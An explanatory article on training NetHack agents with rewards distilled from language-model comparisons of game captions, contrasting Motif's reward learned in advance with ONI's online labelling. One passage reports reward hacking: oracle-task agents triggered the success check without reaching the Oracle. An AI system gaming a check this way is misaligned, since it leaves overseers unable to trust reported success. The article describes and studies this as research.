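# Learning rewards from a language model's preferences over events: in advance or online

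## How a reward can be learned from a language model's comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. At every step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts that network to increase the total reward the agent collects over time.

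Programmers have mostly written rewards by hand for each task. A newer method uses a large language model for part of this work. The model compares short descriptions of two events in the agent's world and picks the better one. A small network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each event a number, and the agent trains on those numbers. Researchers have built this in two ways. In reward learning in advance, they collect the language model's choices, fit the reward model and freeze it before the agent starts to train. In online reward learning, the language model labels events from the agent's current experience, and the reward changes while the agent learns from it.

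### A key before a locked door

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has to open a locked door. Suppose the reward is 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step. This reward is easy to write and matches the goal exactly, but the agent receives 0 when it first picks up the key, just as it does when it walks into a wall. Until it happens to find the key, carry it to the door and use it there, every policy it tries gets the same total reward, so the rewards give no basis for improving the policy. Researchers call such a reward sparse. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in terms of the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the network and which is zero almost everywhere under a sparse reward.

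The example involves two separate problems. The agent must first find the key and the door, which is the problem of exploration. Once the door opens, the training algorithm must work out which of perhaps several hundred earlier actions helped to open it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the fundamental challenges of learning from interaction. Both get harder as the useful action gets further from the reward.

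A person would do better because they know what keys are for. *Motif*, a post from Mila, the Montreal AI institute, describes this knowledge as common sense that people bring to a new situation before they interact with it. The obvious remedy is to write that common sense into the reward by giving the agent a small reward for picking up the key. The literature calls this added reward intrinsic and the task's own reward extrinsic. The agent then trains on a weighted sum of the two, or sometimes on the intrinsic reward alone.

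Writing an intrinsic reward by hand takes expertise, and each new task needs a new one. A long-standing alternative is to reward the agent for anything unfamiliar. That works in small environments, but in a large one almost everything is unfamiliar, including many things that don't help with the task. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about keys, doors and dungeons, so it could plausibly distinguish the useful novelties from the useless ones. The designer still has to decide what to ask it.

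### Why ask for a comparison

The most direct use of a language model would be to let it play, but it would need a text description of everything on the screen and would have to know the controls. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models this way in NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels. When the models chose single game commands, the deepest level they reached averaged 1.19, so they mostly stayed on the first level. When they could use ready-made routines for tasks such as exploring and fighting, the average rose to 2.88.

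Klissarov and colleagues start from the observation that evaluating is often easier than generating. A language model can recognise that opening a door is better than bumping into a wall without knowing which key moves the character north. It needs only a caption, a short text describing what has just happened. The policy network chooses which keys to press.

An annotator (the person or model supplying the labels) could score each event instead of comparing two, but the scores are useful only if the annotator applies the same scale across thousands of questions. Choosing between a key and a wall requires no scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also removed human inconsistency from the test by replacing the people with a program that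 knew the true reward. On simulated robots, a reward model fitted to the program's comparisons worked much better than one fitted to its exact scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so widely. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards roughly to their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

Comparisons do have an advantage, but it depends on the setting, and none of this evidence involves language models. In NetHack, Zheng and colleagues later did about as well as with comparisons by asking a language model whether a single event was helpful. Comparisons are still a sensible default, and a well-understood statistical method can turn them into numbers.

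### From comparisons to numbers

That piece of statistics is the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the number that the reward model gives to event A. The Bradley–Terry model then assumes that the annotator prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. (A reward gap of 2 corresponds to about 350 Elo points.)

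At first the reward model's numbers are arbitrary. Training improves them by minimising the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is small when the model gave a high probability to the label the annotator actually chose. For one pair it is

$$L = -\left[\, t \ln P(A \succ B) + (1 - t) \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here t is 1 if the annotator preferred A, 0 if it preferred B, and ½ if it had no preference. For ties, Klissarov and colleagues take the logarithm of a square root, while Zheng and colleagues give each direction half the weight, but the two forms are algebraically the same.

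Take two captions. A reports that a door has opened, and the reward model currently gives it 2. B reports a bump into a wall and gets 0. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the door is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. What the loss then comes to depends on the label:

| Annotator's label | t | Loss at a gap of 2 | Lowest possible loss | Effect of training on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the door | 1 | 0.13 | approaches 0 | widens it slightly |
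| Prefers the wall | 0 | 2.13 | approaches 0 | shrinks it strongly |
| No preference | ½ | 1.13 | 0.69 | shrinks it moderately |

The last column follows from the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, which is P − t. The derivative is −0.12 for the agreeing label, 0.88 for the disagreeing one and 0.38 for the tie. Its magnitude is therefore about seven times as large when the reward model is confidently wrong as when the label confirms its prediction. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two rewards are equal, but even then it is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Training on a tie therefore brings the rewards of the two events closer together, and a data set full of ties will show a high loss even when the reward model fits it perfectly.

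"No preference" can mean that two options are equally good or that the labeler can't compare them. Christiano and colleagues let people choose between these two answers when comparing clips, and they stored the first as a tie and discarded the second. Motif uses a single label for both ties and cases where the language model is unsure, so the loss pulls the two rewards together in either case.

Since every event gets one number, the reward model can also rank pairs that nobody compared. If the annotator prefers A to B with probability 0.88, and B to C with the same probability, the two reward gaps add up to 4 and the model predicts a preference for A over C with probability 0.98. However, the rewards must form a single ranking, so the model cannot represent cyclic preferences. If the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the best fit gives all three the same reward.

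The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so rewards of 2 and 0 fit the labels exactly as well as 102 and 100, or 0 and −2. The choice among these doesn't matter for the reward model, but it can change how the agent behaves. An agent that collects at least 100 at every step can do very well by staying alive, whereas one that never gets more than 0 has reason to end the episode quickly. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and rescale them to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on them. Any system that learns rewards from comparisons has to make some choice of this kind, because the labels don't determine it.

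The gap between two events' rewards measures how reliably the annotator prefers one to the other, which need not match how much better that event is. If the annotator prefers the door in 88 of every 100 trials, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 2. If the annotator is perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the limits of the network or its training stop the gap from growing. A language model may always prefer two gold pieces to one and always prefer finding a rare artefact to finding nothing, and the loss alone would not make the gap larger in the second case.

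Annotators also make mistakes, and under the plain formula a single careless answer about a pair with a large reward gap produces a large loss. Christiano and colleagues limited this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and the loss on any single label below about 3.

### From human judges to captions

The people in that study watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. A clip's reward was the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots, without access to the true reward. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed. Christiano and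 colleagues calculated that about 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost some $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the roughly $25 spent on computing.

Researchers then applied the technique to chatbots, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback and usually using tens of thousands of human labels. To train a harmless assistant, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced some of the human labels with a language model's. A chat model wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to one of roughly ten written principles. The researchers used these answers and human judgements about helpfulness to train a preference model, which does the job of the reward model described above, and then used it to train the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred this assistant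 to ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

A language model can judge a chatbot's output directly because it is text. An agent in a game produces screens and button presses, which the language models of the time could not easily read, so researchers used captions instead. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues built Motif, which learns its reward in advance from a language model's comparisons of captions. A year later, Zheng and colleagues built ONI, which learns its reward online. Both groups tested their systems in NetHack, and much of the evidence about the two approaches comes from that game.

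### NetHack and its tasks

In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player descends through more than fifty dungeon levels to retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, then has to escape with it and offer it to a god. The program generates new levels for each game, so an agent cannot memorise a route. There are more than 450 kinds of item and 580 types of monster, and death ends the game. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, turned it into a research tool with 93 possible actions, including walking, kicking and praying. Its speed was an important attraction, because agents of this sort need hundreds of millions of steps or more. On a laptop it ran about 14,400 steps per second, against about 60 for a comparable Minecraft environment.

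NetHack is still far from solved, at least for the agents in the recent comparison by Cupiał and colleagues. GPT-5, the strongest of their fourteen models though no longer among the newest, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games when it could call ready-made routines, and in 3% when it could not. Level 4 is early in a very long game, and nearly all NetHack results are about this opening part.

NetHack is convenient for learning from comparisons because the game prints messages at the top of the screen that can serve as captions. According to Klissarov and colleagues, a message appears on about 10% to 20% of screens, and these messages report good events such as killing a monster, bad ones such as starving, and neutral ones. In an environment without them, a separate model would have to write the captions. A language model that reads only captions can't judge what they omit, so a slow loss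 of health or a clever retreat earns no reward unless the game prints a message about it.

Four ways of testing agents recur in this work.

In the score task, the extrinsic reward at each step is the increase in the game's score. Early on, most of it comes from killing monsters and descending. The reward is dense because the score rises fairly often, but it is an imperfect measure of skill. Küttler and colleagues point out that experts can win the game while keeping their score as low as possible.

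The staircase task has a sparse reward. In its original form, the agent had 1,000 steps to reach the stairs down from the first level and received a reward of 100 for doing so. Klissarov and colleagues instead give a reward of 50 for entering the second level, and they added two harder versions that reward the agent only for reaching the third or the fourth level. Zheng and colleagues use these harder versions.

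The oracle task has an even sparser reward. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the Oracle, a character found somewhere between levels five and nine. Küttler and colleagues set this reward at 1,000, while the Motif and ONI experiments used 50, so raw rewards from the different papers cannot be compared directly. None of the original agents learned the task, though one reached the Oracle once by chance.

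Finally, an agent can play with only the intrinsic reward and no task reward. This setting has no official measure of success, so Zheng and colleagues track signs of progress: the character's experience level, the depth it reaches, the gold it collects and the number of distinct places it visits. This test shows more directly than the other three what the language model's preferences lead an agent to do.

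### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" has two uses in this literature, and confusing them makes the two approaches look further apart than they are.

In its older use, "online" describes how the policy learns. An agent learns online if it acts in the environment and trains on what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the analyst has a fixed log of past decisions and cannot go back to try others (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Motif and ONI are both online in this sense, because their agents play NetHack throughout training and learn from their own games. Motif does use a stored data set, but only to obtain the language model's comparisons. The data set contains observations without actions or rewards, and the policy never trains on it.

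The other use concerns the reward, and it separates the two approaches by when the annotator supplies its labels and whether the reward model changes while the policy is training. In reward learning in advance, all labels come from experience gathered beforehand, perhaps by other agents, and the reward stays fixed for the whole run. In online reward learning, labels come from the current agent's own games and keep changing the reward. Intermediate arrangements are possible, such as pausing training now and then to label a fresh batch of events and refit the reward model.

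The division between learning a reward in advance and learning it online is older than the use of language models as annotators. Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons throughout training, updating the policy and the reward model in parallel, and reported that this worked better than collecting all the comparisons at the start. Bai and colleagues collected their AI comparisons and finished training the preference model before reinforcement learning began.

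The difference matters when an agent reaches somewhere new, such as a dungeon level that no labelled caption describes. A fixed reward model will still assign each new message a reward by extrapolating from the messages it saw in training, and any errors will last until the run ends. With online learning, the language model can label the new messages, and their rewards can improve. But the same update may also change the reward for things the agent learned to do long before, so the policy has to keep adjusting to a changing reward.

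## The case for learning the reward in advance

Klissarov and colleagues built Motif before ONI existed, and the main alternative they had in mind was having a language model play the game itself. Much of their argument therefore supports any reward distilled from a language model, whether or not it changes during training. Only part of it depends on finishing the reward before training the agent.

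### Judging without knowing the controls

The general argument is that judging is easier than acting for a language model. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four settings: tasks on web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. In one condition, GPT-4o chose every action, aided by worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and rounds of self-criticism. In the other, less capable open models only compared observations, and reinforcement learning agents trained on the resulting rewards. These agents matched GPT-4o on the web tasks and beat it in the other three settings.

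To find out why, the researchers gave the language model an observation and an action and asked it to pick the true next observation from two candidates, one of them random. They also asked it to pick the action that had led from one observation to the next. It did relatively poorly on both tests, which suggests that it didn't understand well what the available actions did. Wordle didn't fit this explanation, so something else must have hurt GPT-4o there.

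The comparison was uneven, though, because the reinforcement learning agents trained in each environment and GPT-4o did not. The experiment shows that a language model's knowledge can be useful as a reward where the model can't yet use that knowledge to play. It doesn't show how a language model trained by playing the game would compare. Cupiał and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models had still not closed the gap, at least in NetHack.

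Motif's annotator works from captions and needs no information about the agent's controls. An annotator that accepts images doesn't need captions either. In *SENSEI* (2025), GPT-4 compares pairs of images by how interesting they are, and a reward model distilled in advance from its answers then guides an agent's exploration.

An annotator that doesn't know which actions the agent can take may encourage it to attempt things it can't do. Klissarov and colleagues found that their annotator encouraged the agent to seek armour and weapons, which is normally good play in NetHack, but the score task didn't include the actions for using them. Part of Motif's reward processing exists to limit the harm this causes.

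### What finishing the reward first adds

All of this would also hold for a reward learned online. Learning the reward in advance has the further advantage of letting a person examine it before any agent trains on it. Motif's reward model for NetHack takes only the game message as input, so a researcher can sort a large set of messages by reward and read the top and bottom of the list. In an online system, such a list goes out of date the next time the reward model is updated.

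The stored observations can also be reused. Klissarov and colleagues released code that includes one set of observation pairs with eight sets of labels, made with three sizes of language model, five versions of the instruction and two wordings of the prompt. Because the pairs never change, any difference between two sets of labels must come from the annotator or the prompt. In an online system, a new prompt changes how the agent behaves and therefore which events the annotator sees, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference in the labels.

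These conveniences are real, but the Motif paper says it left out further updates to the reward "for simplicity", and doesn't present freezing it as a matter of principle. The paper also says that a frozen reward assumes the stored observations have sufficient coverage. The players who produced those observations need not have been good.

### How Motif gets its labels

Motif's observations came from CDGPT5, which is a reinforcement learning agent and not a language model, despite its name. Klissarov and colleagues trained it for a billion steps to maximise the game score, and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps. They did this in ten independent training runs, which produced about 10,000 games and about 10 million observations. The games come from every stage of training, so they include both a beginner's mistakes and fairly competent play.

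Klissarov and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs from these observations. Their sample must have favoured screens with text. Messages appear on at most a fifth of NetHack's screens, so nearly two thirds of uniformly drawn pairs would have had two blank messages, but only 5% to 10% of the pairs they drew had identical messages, blank or otherwise. They labelled the identical pairs as ties without querying the language model.

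The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, annotated the remaining pairs. Before choosing it, the researchers asked it about NetHack and got a detailed answer that covered the Amulet of Yendor and permanent death. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

The prompt tells Llama 2 to act as an honest judge of good play and progress. Before answering, the model has to write what it knows about NetHack, name the goal of the game, analyse the two messages and compare them. It then answers 1, 2 or None in a fixed format. The default prompt also asks it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The "zero-knowledge" version leaves out this request, so the model has to infer what counts as progress.

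A short program searches the reply for the verdict. If it finds none, it prompts the model again in the same conversation for an answer in the right format. If that also fails, the pair is dropped from the data. Most versions of the prompt produced a usable answer about 90% of the time.

In one published reply, Llama 2 compared a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet with the message "It's solid stone." It preferred the first because the staircase offered a chance of going deeper into the dungeon, but the message says "There is a staircase up here," and a staircase up doesn't lead deeper. The reasoning makes the label easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is right, and the training data keep only the label.

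### From labels to a usable reward

The reward model is a small convolutional network that processes the message character by character. It trains on 80% of the labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier, and the other 20% are held out to check it. The loss on the held-out pairs levelled off within ten passes through the data. Because the message is the network's only input, "You kill the newt!" gets the same reward whether the character is in perfect health or about to die.

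These raw numbers still need some work. Motif first subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. An average message then gets 0, and a message one standard deviation above average gets 1. The next two steps are a cut and a division. For a message m with normalised reward r(m), the intrinsic reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r(m)}{N(m)^{3}} & \text{if } r(m) \geq \epsilon \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

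Here ε is the median of the rewards, and N(m), the episodic count, is the number of times message m has appeared in the current game.

Klissarov and colleagues make the cut because the annotator is imperfect, and they would rather lose information than train on noise. Everything in the lower half becomes 0, so the agent sees no difference between a slightly dull event and a disastrous one. Motif almost never punishes. (The cut is at the median and the zero point is at the mean, so if the median is a little below the mean, a few slightly negative rewards survive.)

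Dividing by the cube of the count makes repetition nearly worthless. Take a message with a normalised reward of 1.2:

| Appearance in this game | Divided by | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 8 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| Third | 27 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| Fourth | 64 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The total reward for the message never exceeds about 1.44, however often it returns, because the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … converges to roughly 1.20. An agent that repeatedly opens and closes the same door earns hardly more than one that opens it once. To keep earning reward, an agent must find messages it hasn't yet seen in this game. An agent that keeps trying to use an object it has no action for also soon stops being rewarded for it. The method fails on the score task without the count.

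The count applies to each message's exact wording. Killing a newt and killing a gecko produce different messages, so each earns its full reward the first time. The same goes for picking up three gold pieces and picking up four. This crude rule pushes the agent towards variety without anyone having to define it.

The weights of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards depend on the task. In the score task, both are 0.1. In the tasks with sparse rewards, the intrinsic weight is still 0.1 but the extrinsic weight is 10. Reaching the right staircase then contributes 50 × 10 = 500, while opening the first door might contribute 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. The much smaller intrinsic reward still matters because an agent can learn only from it until it first reaches the staircase.

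### What the agents achieved

Klissarov and colleagues ran their main experiments with ten seeds for each method. The main baselines were an agent that received only the task's reward and one that also received a bonus from random network distillation (RND), an established method that rewards unfamiliar observations. All the methods used the same underlying learning algorithm.

The best-known result is on the score task, where an agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward scored higher than one trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both rewards scored higher still. RND and two other novelty methods gave no significant improvement over training on the score alone.

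The agent trained only on the intrinsic reward outscores the agent trained on score, largely because of how they play. The agent trained on score heads down the dungeon quickly, because new levels bring points and gold, and meets monsters it is too weak to fight. The agent with only the intrinsic reward kills more monsters, gains more experience and lives longer. An agent trained on both rewards uses its better combat skills to go deeper, but dies sooner than the agent with only the intrinsic reward.

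The comparison needs some qualification because the intrinsic reward drew on information about the test. The default prompt mentions the score and names three ways of raising it. The agent still did well with the zero-knowledge prompt, but the default prompt's extra sentence raised its score significantly. The stored games also came from agents that had trained on the score, although Motif did more than copy them, since its agents sometimes doubled the performance of those earlier agents.

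The staircase results are more mixed. In the easiest version, where the agent has to reach level 2, Motif learned faster but RND finished with a higher success rate. When the reward came only at level 3 or level 4, agents with the task reward alone and agents with RND never succeeded, whereas Motif made significant progress with its intrinsic reward alone and more with both rewards. Some other baselines made gains at level 4, but only with access to the task reward. Motif's success rate at level 3 rose with the size of the annotator, from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions.

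D'Oro reports in *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack* that agents in the oracle task never found the Oracle with the task reward alone or the intrinsic reward alone. With the two combined, the environment recorded a success about 30% of the time, but the agents had found a way to trigger the success check without going to the Oracle.

### Rewards that anticipate

Motif's highest-rated messages help explain why its intrinsic reward was so effective. Some report an achievement, such as descending the stairs or killing a cave spider. Others report events that have no value in themselves: "The door opens.", "You find a hidden passage.", "With great effort you move the boulder." Opening a door adds no points but may give access to a new room.

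Klissarov and colleagues call these rewards anticipatory, a term from earlier work on how people train learning agents. The agent receives a reward when an event makes later progress likely, before that progress happens. If opening a door leads to a staircase 200 steps later, a reward at the door lets the agent learn almost immediately to open doors. Ordinary novelty bonuses don't help in this way, because the agent receives them only after reaching the unfamiliar place.

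An anticipatory reward resembles what reinforcement learning calls a value function, an estimate of the total future reward that a policy will collect from a given situation. Klissarov and colleagues, who compared language models as players and as judges, measured this resemblance in a small grid world where the agent needs a key to get through a locked door to a goal. The learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. The agent reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps that a similar agent needed when rewarded only at the goal.

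They also compared learned rewards with the value functions of agents at different stages of training, and found a stronger correlation late in training than early on. In Wordle, they coded a near-optimal player, and the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with that player's value function. This is probably the best theoretical argument for learning the reward in advance. If the annotator's preferences already resemble those of a good player, they needn't depend on how well the current agent plays.

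But this resemblance to a value function also creates a risk. A value function estimates future reward, and Motif gives the agent something like that estimate as a reward each time a message appears. Without the division by the episodic count, an agent could keep collecting reward for messages about a door without ever going through it.

The lowest-rated messages are mostly sensible too. They include "Unknown command 'M'." and messages about collapsing under a heavy load and kicking the character's pet kitten. Some ratings are puzzling, though. Swapping places with the kitten, which is harmless and happens constantly, is near the bottom, and a message about a wall is in the top group. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general preference for longer messages. Being able to inspect the reward is useful in practice because a researcher can spot all of this before training an agent.

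How an agent treats its pet is a good test of whether such preferences affect its behaviour. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on Motif's intrinsic reward did so 33.4% of the time and achieved a better score. The spread was about 25 percentage points, so agents in some runs must have killed their pets much more often than in others. Motif's agents probably killed their pets less often because the intrinsic reward gives little or nothing for it, not because it punishes the killing.

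### Steering by relabelling

The annotator takes instructions in plain language, so a researcher can ask for an agent that plays differently. Klissarov and colleagues kept the 500,000 pairs, changed one part of the prompt and had Llama 2 relabel them all. They trained three agents this way, with five seeds each, and compared each with an agent trained from the zero-knowledge prompt.

| Agent | What the prompt asks for | Change in the relevant measure | 95% interval | Messages that rose in the ranking |
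|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Gold, without fighting or descending | +106% gold | 64% to 157% | "$ - 2 gold pieces."; "You hear someone counting money." |
| Descender | Going down, without fighting or gold | +17% descents | 9% to 26% | "The door resists!"; "You can see again." |
| Monster Slayer | Combat, without gold or descending | +150% kills | 140% to 161% | "You hit the newt."; "You miss the newt." |

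The effects on gold and combat are large for such a small edit, but the effect on descending is modest. This may be because the comparison agent was already strongly encouraged to descend, since Llama 2's preferences already reflect that going down is how players make progress in NetHack.

The messages also show how literally the language model can interpret an instruction. The Monster Slayer prompt asks for combat and makes no exception for pets, and one of the messages that rose most in the ranking was the game's confirmation message for attacking the little dog. Under the default prompt, attacking the pet had been among the least encouraged actions. Inspecting the ranking would have revealed this change before training.

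Only the set of observations carries over from one goal to the next. Each new goal needs new labels, a new reward model and a new agent trained from scratch, which is a weakness when the tasks keep changing. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) uses Motif as a baseline in a series of planning tasks and reports better transfer from its own system, in which a language model builds a library of reusable symbols and rules.

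### MaestroMotif and separate skills

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) addresses changing tasks by dividing the agent's behaviour into skills. Some instructions are hard to express as one reward. For example, an agent may have to find the Gnomish Mines (a side branch of the dungeon), get hungry, eat something there, and only then go to the Oracle's level. Whether going down the stairs is good depends on how much of the plan the agent has completed, and a single number for each message can't express that.

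MaestroMotif therefore learns a separate reward for each of five skills. The Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender looks for stairs down, the Ascender looks for stairs up, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to find out whether items are cursed. A person describes each skill in a sentence or two. The annotator, now Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, labels pairs of observations according to each description, and a reward model learns from the labels as in Motif.

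A larger version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, writes short Python programs that determine when a skill may start, when it must stop and which one comes next during training. One neural network then learns all five skills, with an extra input that identifies the active one. When a user later describes a new task, the large model writes a new program for choosing among the skills, and the agent needs no further training. The model also writes a test for the new program and has up to three rounds to correct the program.

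MaestroMotif's most instructive change is to show the annotator more than the game messages. Early experiments showed that messages alone didn't provide enough context for such specific preferences, so the annotator also reads some of the character's statistics, including the dungeon level and experience level, and how things have changed over the last 100 steps. The recent changes matter because a hungry character is getting worse if it was full before, but recovering if it was nearly fainting.

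Without the statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of the full system's. It fell by a similar amount when the annotator had the statistics but not the changes. The researchers also added recordings of human games to the ones played by a Motif agent, because people reach situations that the agent never does. The system needed this extra data for its full performance. To extend the coverage of a reward learned in advance, someone has to find the missing experience elsewhere and add it before training begins.

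MaestroMotif also processes rewards differently from Motif. It counts repetitions over the last 20 steps instead of the whole game, so that it can work in environments where a full count is impractical. It also applies a much stricter threshold, keeping only the top 15% of rewards for most skills and the top 5% for the Discoverer. The agent learns only from these rewards and gets none from the game.

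Klissarov and colleagues averaged the results over nine combinations, from three skill training runs with three generated programs each. For comparison, they trained Motif separately on every task, and did the same with an agent that received the task's own reward plus the game score. They also had a Llama model play directly. The first three rows below are success rates and the rest are average counts.

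| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward plus score | Language model playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Items identified by price | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses at an altar | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

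On three tasks that combined several goals, MaestroMotif succeeded 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9% of the time. Neither Motif nor the language model playing directly ever succeeded. The 7.9% is for the instruction about the Mines, the meal and the Oracle's level, which MaestroMotif could carry out, but not reliably.

MaestroMotif had more human advice than the original Motif, but Motif's success rate in reaching the Mines stayed at 9% even when its prompt contained all the same information, including the skill descriptions and the generated program. How the skills were trained mattered more. When the agent practised each skill in separate games, it never learned several of them properly, presumably because a Merchant skill that can't navigate the dungeon never meets a shopkeeper. When the skills alternated within the same game, the agent learned the easier ones first and used them to reach places where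 it could practise the harder ones.

This success is partly due to using skills at all, however they are trained. The ready-made routines that Cupiał and colleagues gave their models in 2026 were 78 skills written in Python, with no learned reward. GPT-5 reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games with these routines and in 3% without them. The first figure is almost the same as MaestroMotif's 46%, but the two systems had different instructions and actions, so this isn't a fair comparison. MaestroMotif takes less programming, because its designers described five skills in plain language and left the details of fighting, searching and bargaining to reinforcement learning.

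## The case for learning reward and policy together

Zheng and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on Motif, built ONI because they objected to the stored games that Motif learns from. An intrinsic reward is supposed to help when the task's own reward is too sparse to learn from, but Motif's games came from agents trained on the NetHack score, which is a dense reward. They argue that collecting varied experience often requires a reward that an agent can already learn from, in which case Motif would depend on the kind of reward it is meant to provide.

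This matters most in the oracle task and the harder staircase tasks, where the agent is supposed to have only a rare reward at the end. Motif starts these tasks with a reward model built from games that other agents played for points. Zheng and colleagues consider Motif strictly inapplicable to an agent with no task reward at all, because it assumes that a dense reward exists somewhere.

Supporters of learning reward and policy together also object that, with labelling in advance, the agent can't start training until the language model has finished labelling, which can take several days of GPU time.

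### How much Motif depends on the score

The charge of circularity fairly describes how the researchers made Motif's data set, but Klissarov and colleagues had partly tested whether Motif needed such good data. They removed every pair that included an observation from a game scoring above a set maximum, which they lowered in steps from 1,300 points to 400. At each step, they fitted a new reward model and trained new agents. In a second test, they removed both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring games, which made the data less varied.

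Motif's performance dropped very little until the cuts to its data set became severe. It still did well when the data included no game above 700 points, and when the top and bottom quarters of the games were removed. Each of these cuts left about 100,000 of the original 500,000 pairs. Performance collapsed only when the maximum was 400 points or the top and bottom 35% of games were removed, which left a few tens of thousands of pairs. Since every cut also shrank the data set, the collapse may have come from too few pairs rather than from poor players.

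So Motif doesn't need games from skilled players, but it might still need games from players trained on a dense reward. Even the low-scoring games in this data set were played by agents trained on the score, perhaps early in their training or when they met a dangerous monster too soon. The agents in this test also received the task's reward alongside Motif's, which would have reduced any loss in performance.

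A stronger answer to the objection would be to collect the data without score-trained players. MaestroMotif does this only in part. Klissarov and colleagues took much of its data from a Motif agent, whose reward was itself learned from those players' games. They also added recordings of human games, which don't depend on those players, but few environments have an archive like NetHack's.

In Dai and colleagues' planning tasks, an agent driven only by novelty, with no task reward, collected observations. A language model compared them, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. On held-out pairs, the reward model predicted the language model's preference 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. This is weaker support for Zheng and colleagues than it looks, because the language model also lacked the task's goal. It incorrectly inferred that the agent had to go to a particular place,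 and better data might not have corrected that.

### How ONI labels events during play

ONI labels what the agent is doing now, so it needs no stored games. Zheng and colleagues built it on Sample Factory, an existing program for fast reinforcement learning. ONI runs 480 copies of NetHack at once on one machine, producing about 32,000 steps per second. Separate processes play the games, choose the actions and update the policy, so none has to wait for the others. The language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, runs on a second machine.

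The language model is far slower than the games and can label at most about 0.04% of the observations. Zheng and colleagues let the games continue and labeled whatever the language model had time for, instead of pausing the games until the labels arrived. This kept 80% to 95% of the original speed.

Suppose one of the games prints "You find a hidden passage." In the two simpler versions of ONI, the caption is then handled like this:

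1. The learner, which is the process that updates the policy, looks for the caption in a table of labels.
2. If the caption isn't there, the learner adds it to a queue.
3. Another process takes the newest caption from the queue, inserts it into a prompt and sends it to the language model.
4. When the answer comes back, the learner stores the label in the table.
5. The learner goes on updating the policy with the latest games and, if there is a reward model, updates that too with the stored labels.

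The queue is last in, first out. If the agent has just learned to reach the second dungeon level, captions from that level go ahead of older ones. Labelling therefore follows the agent's current behaviour, but an old caption may go unlabelled for a very long time if new ones keep arriving. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for its simplicity and suggest that a system could instead pick the captions the reward model is least certain about.

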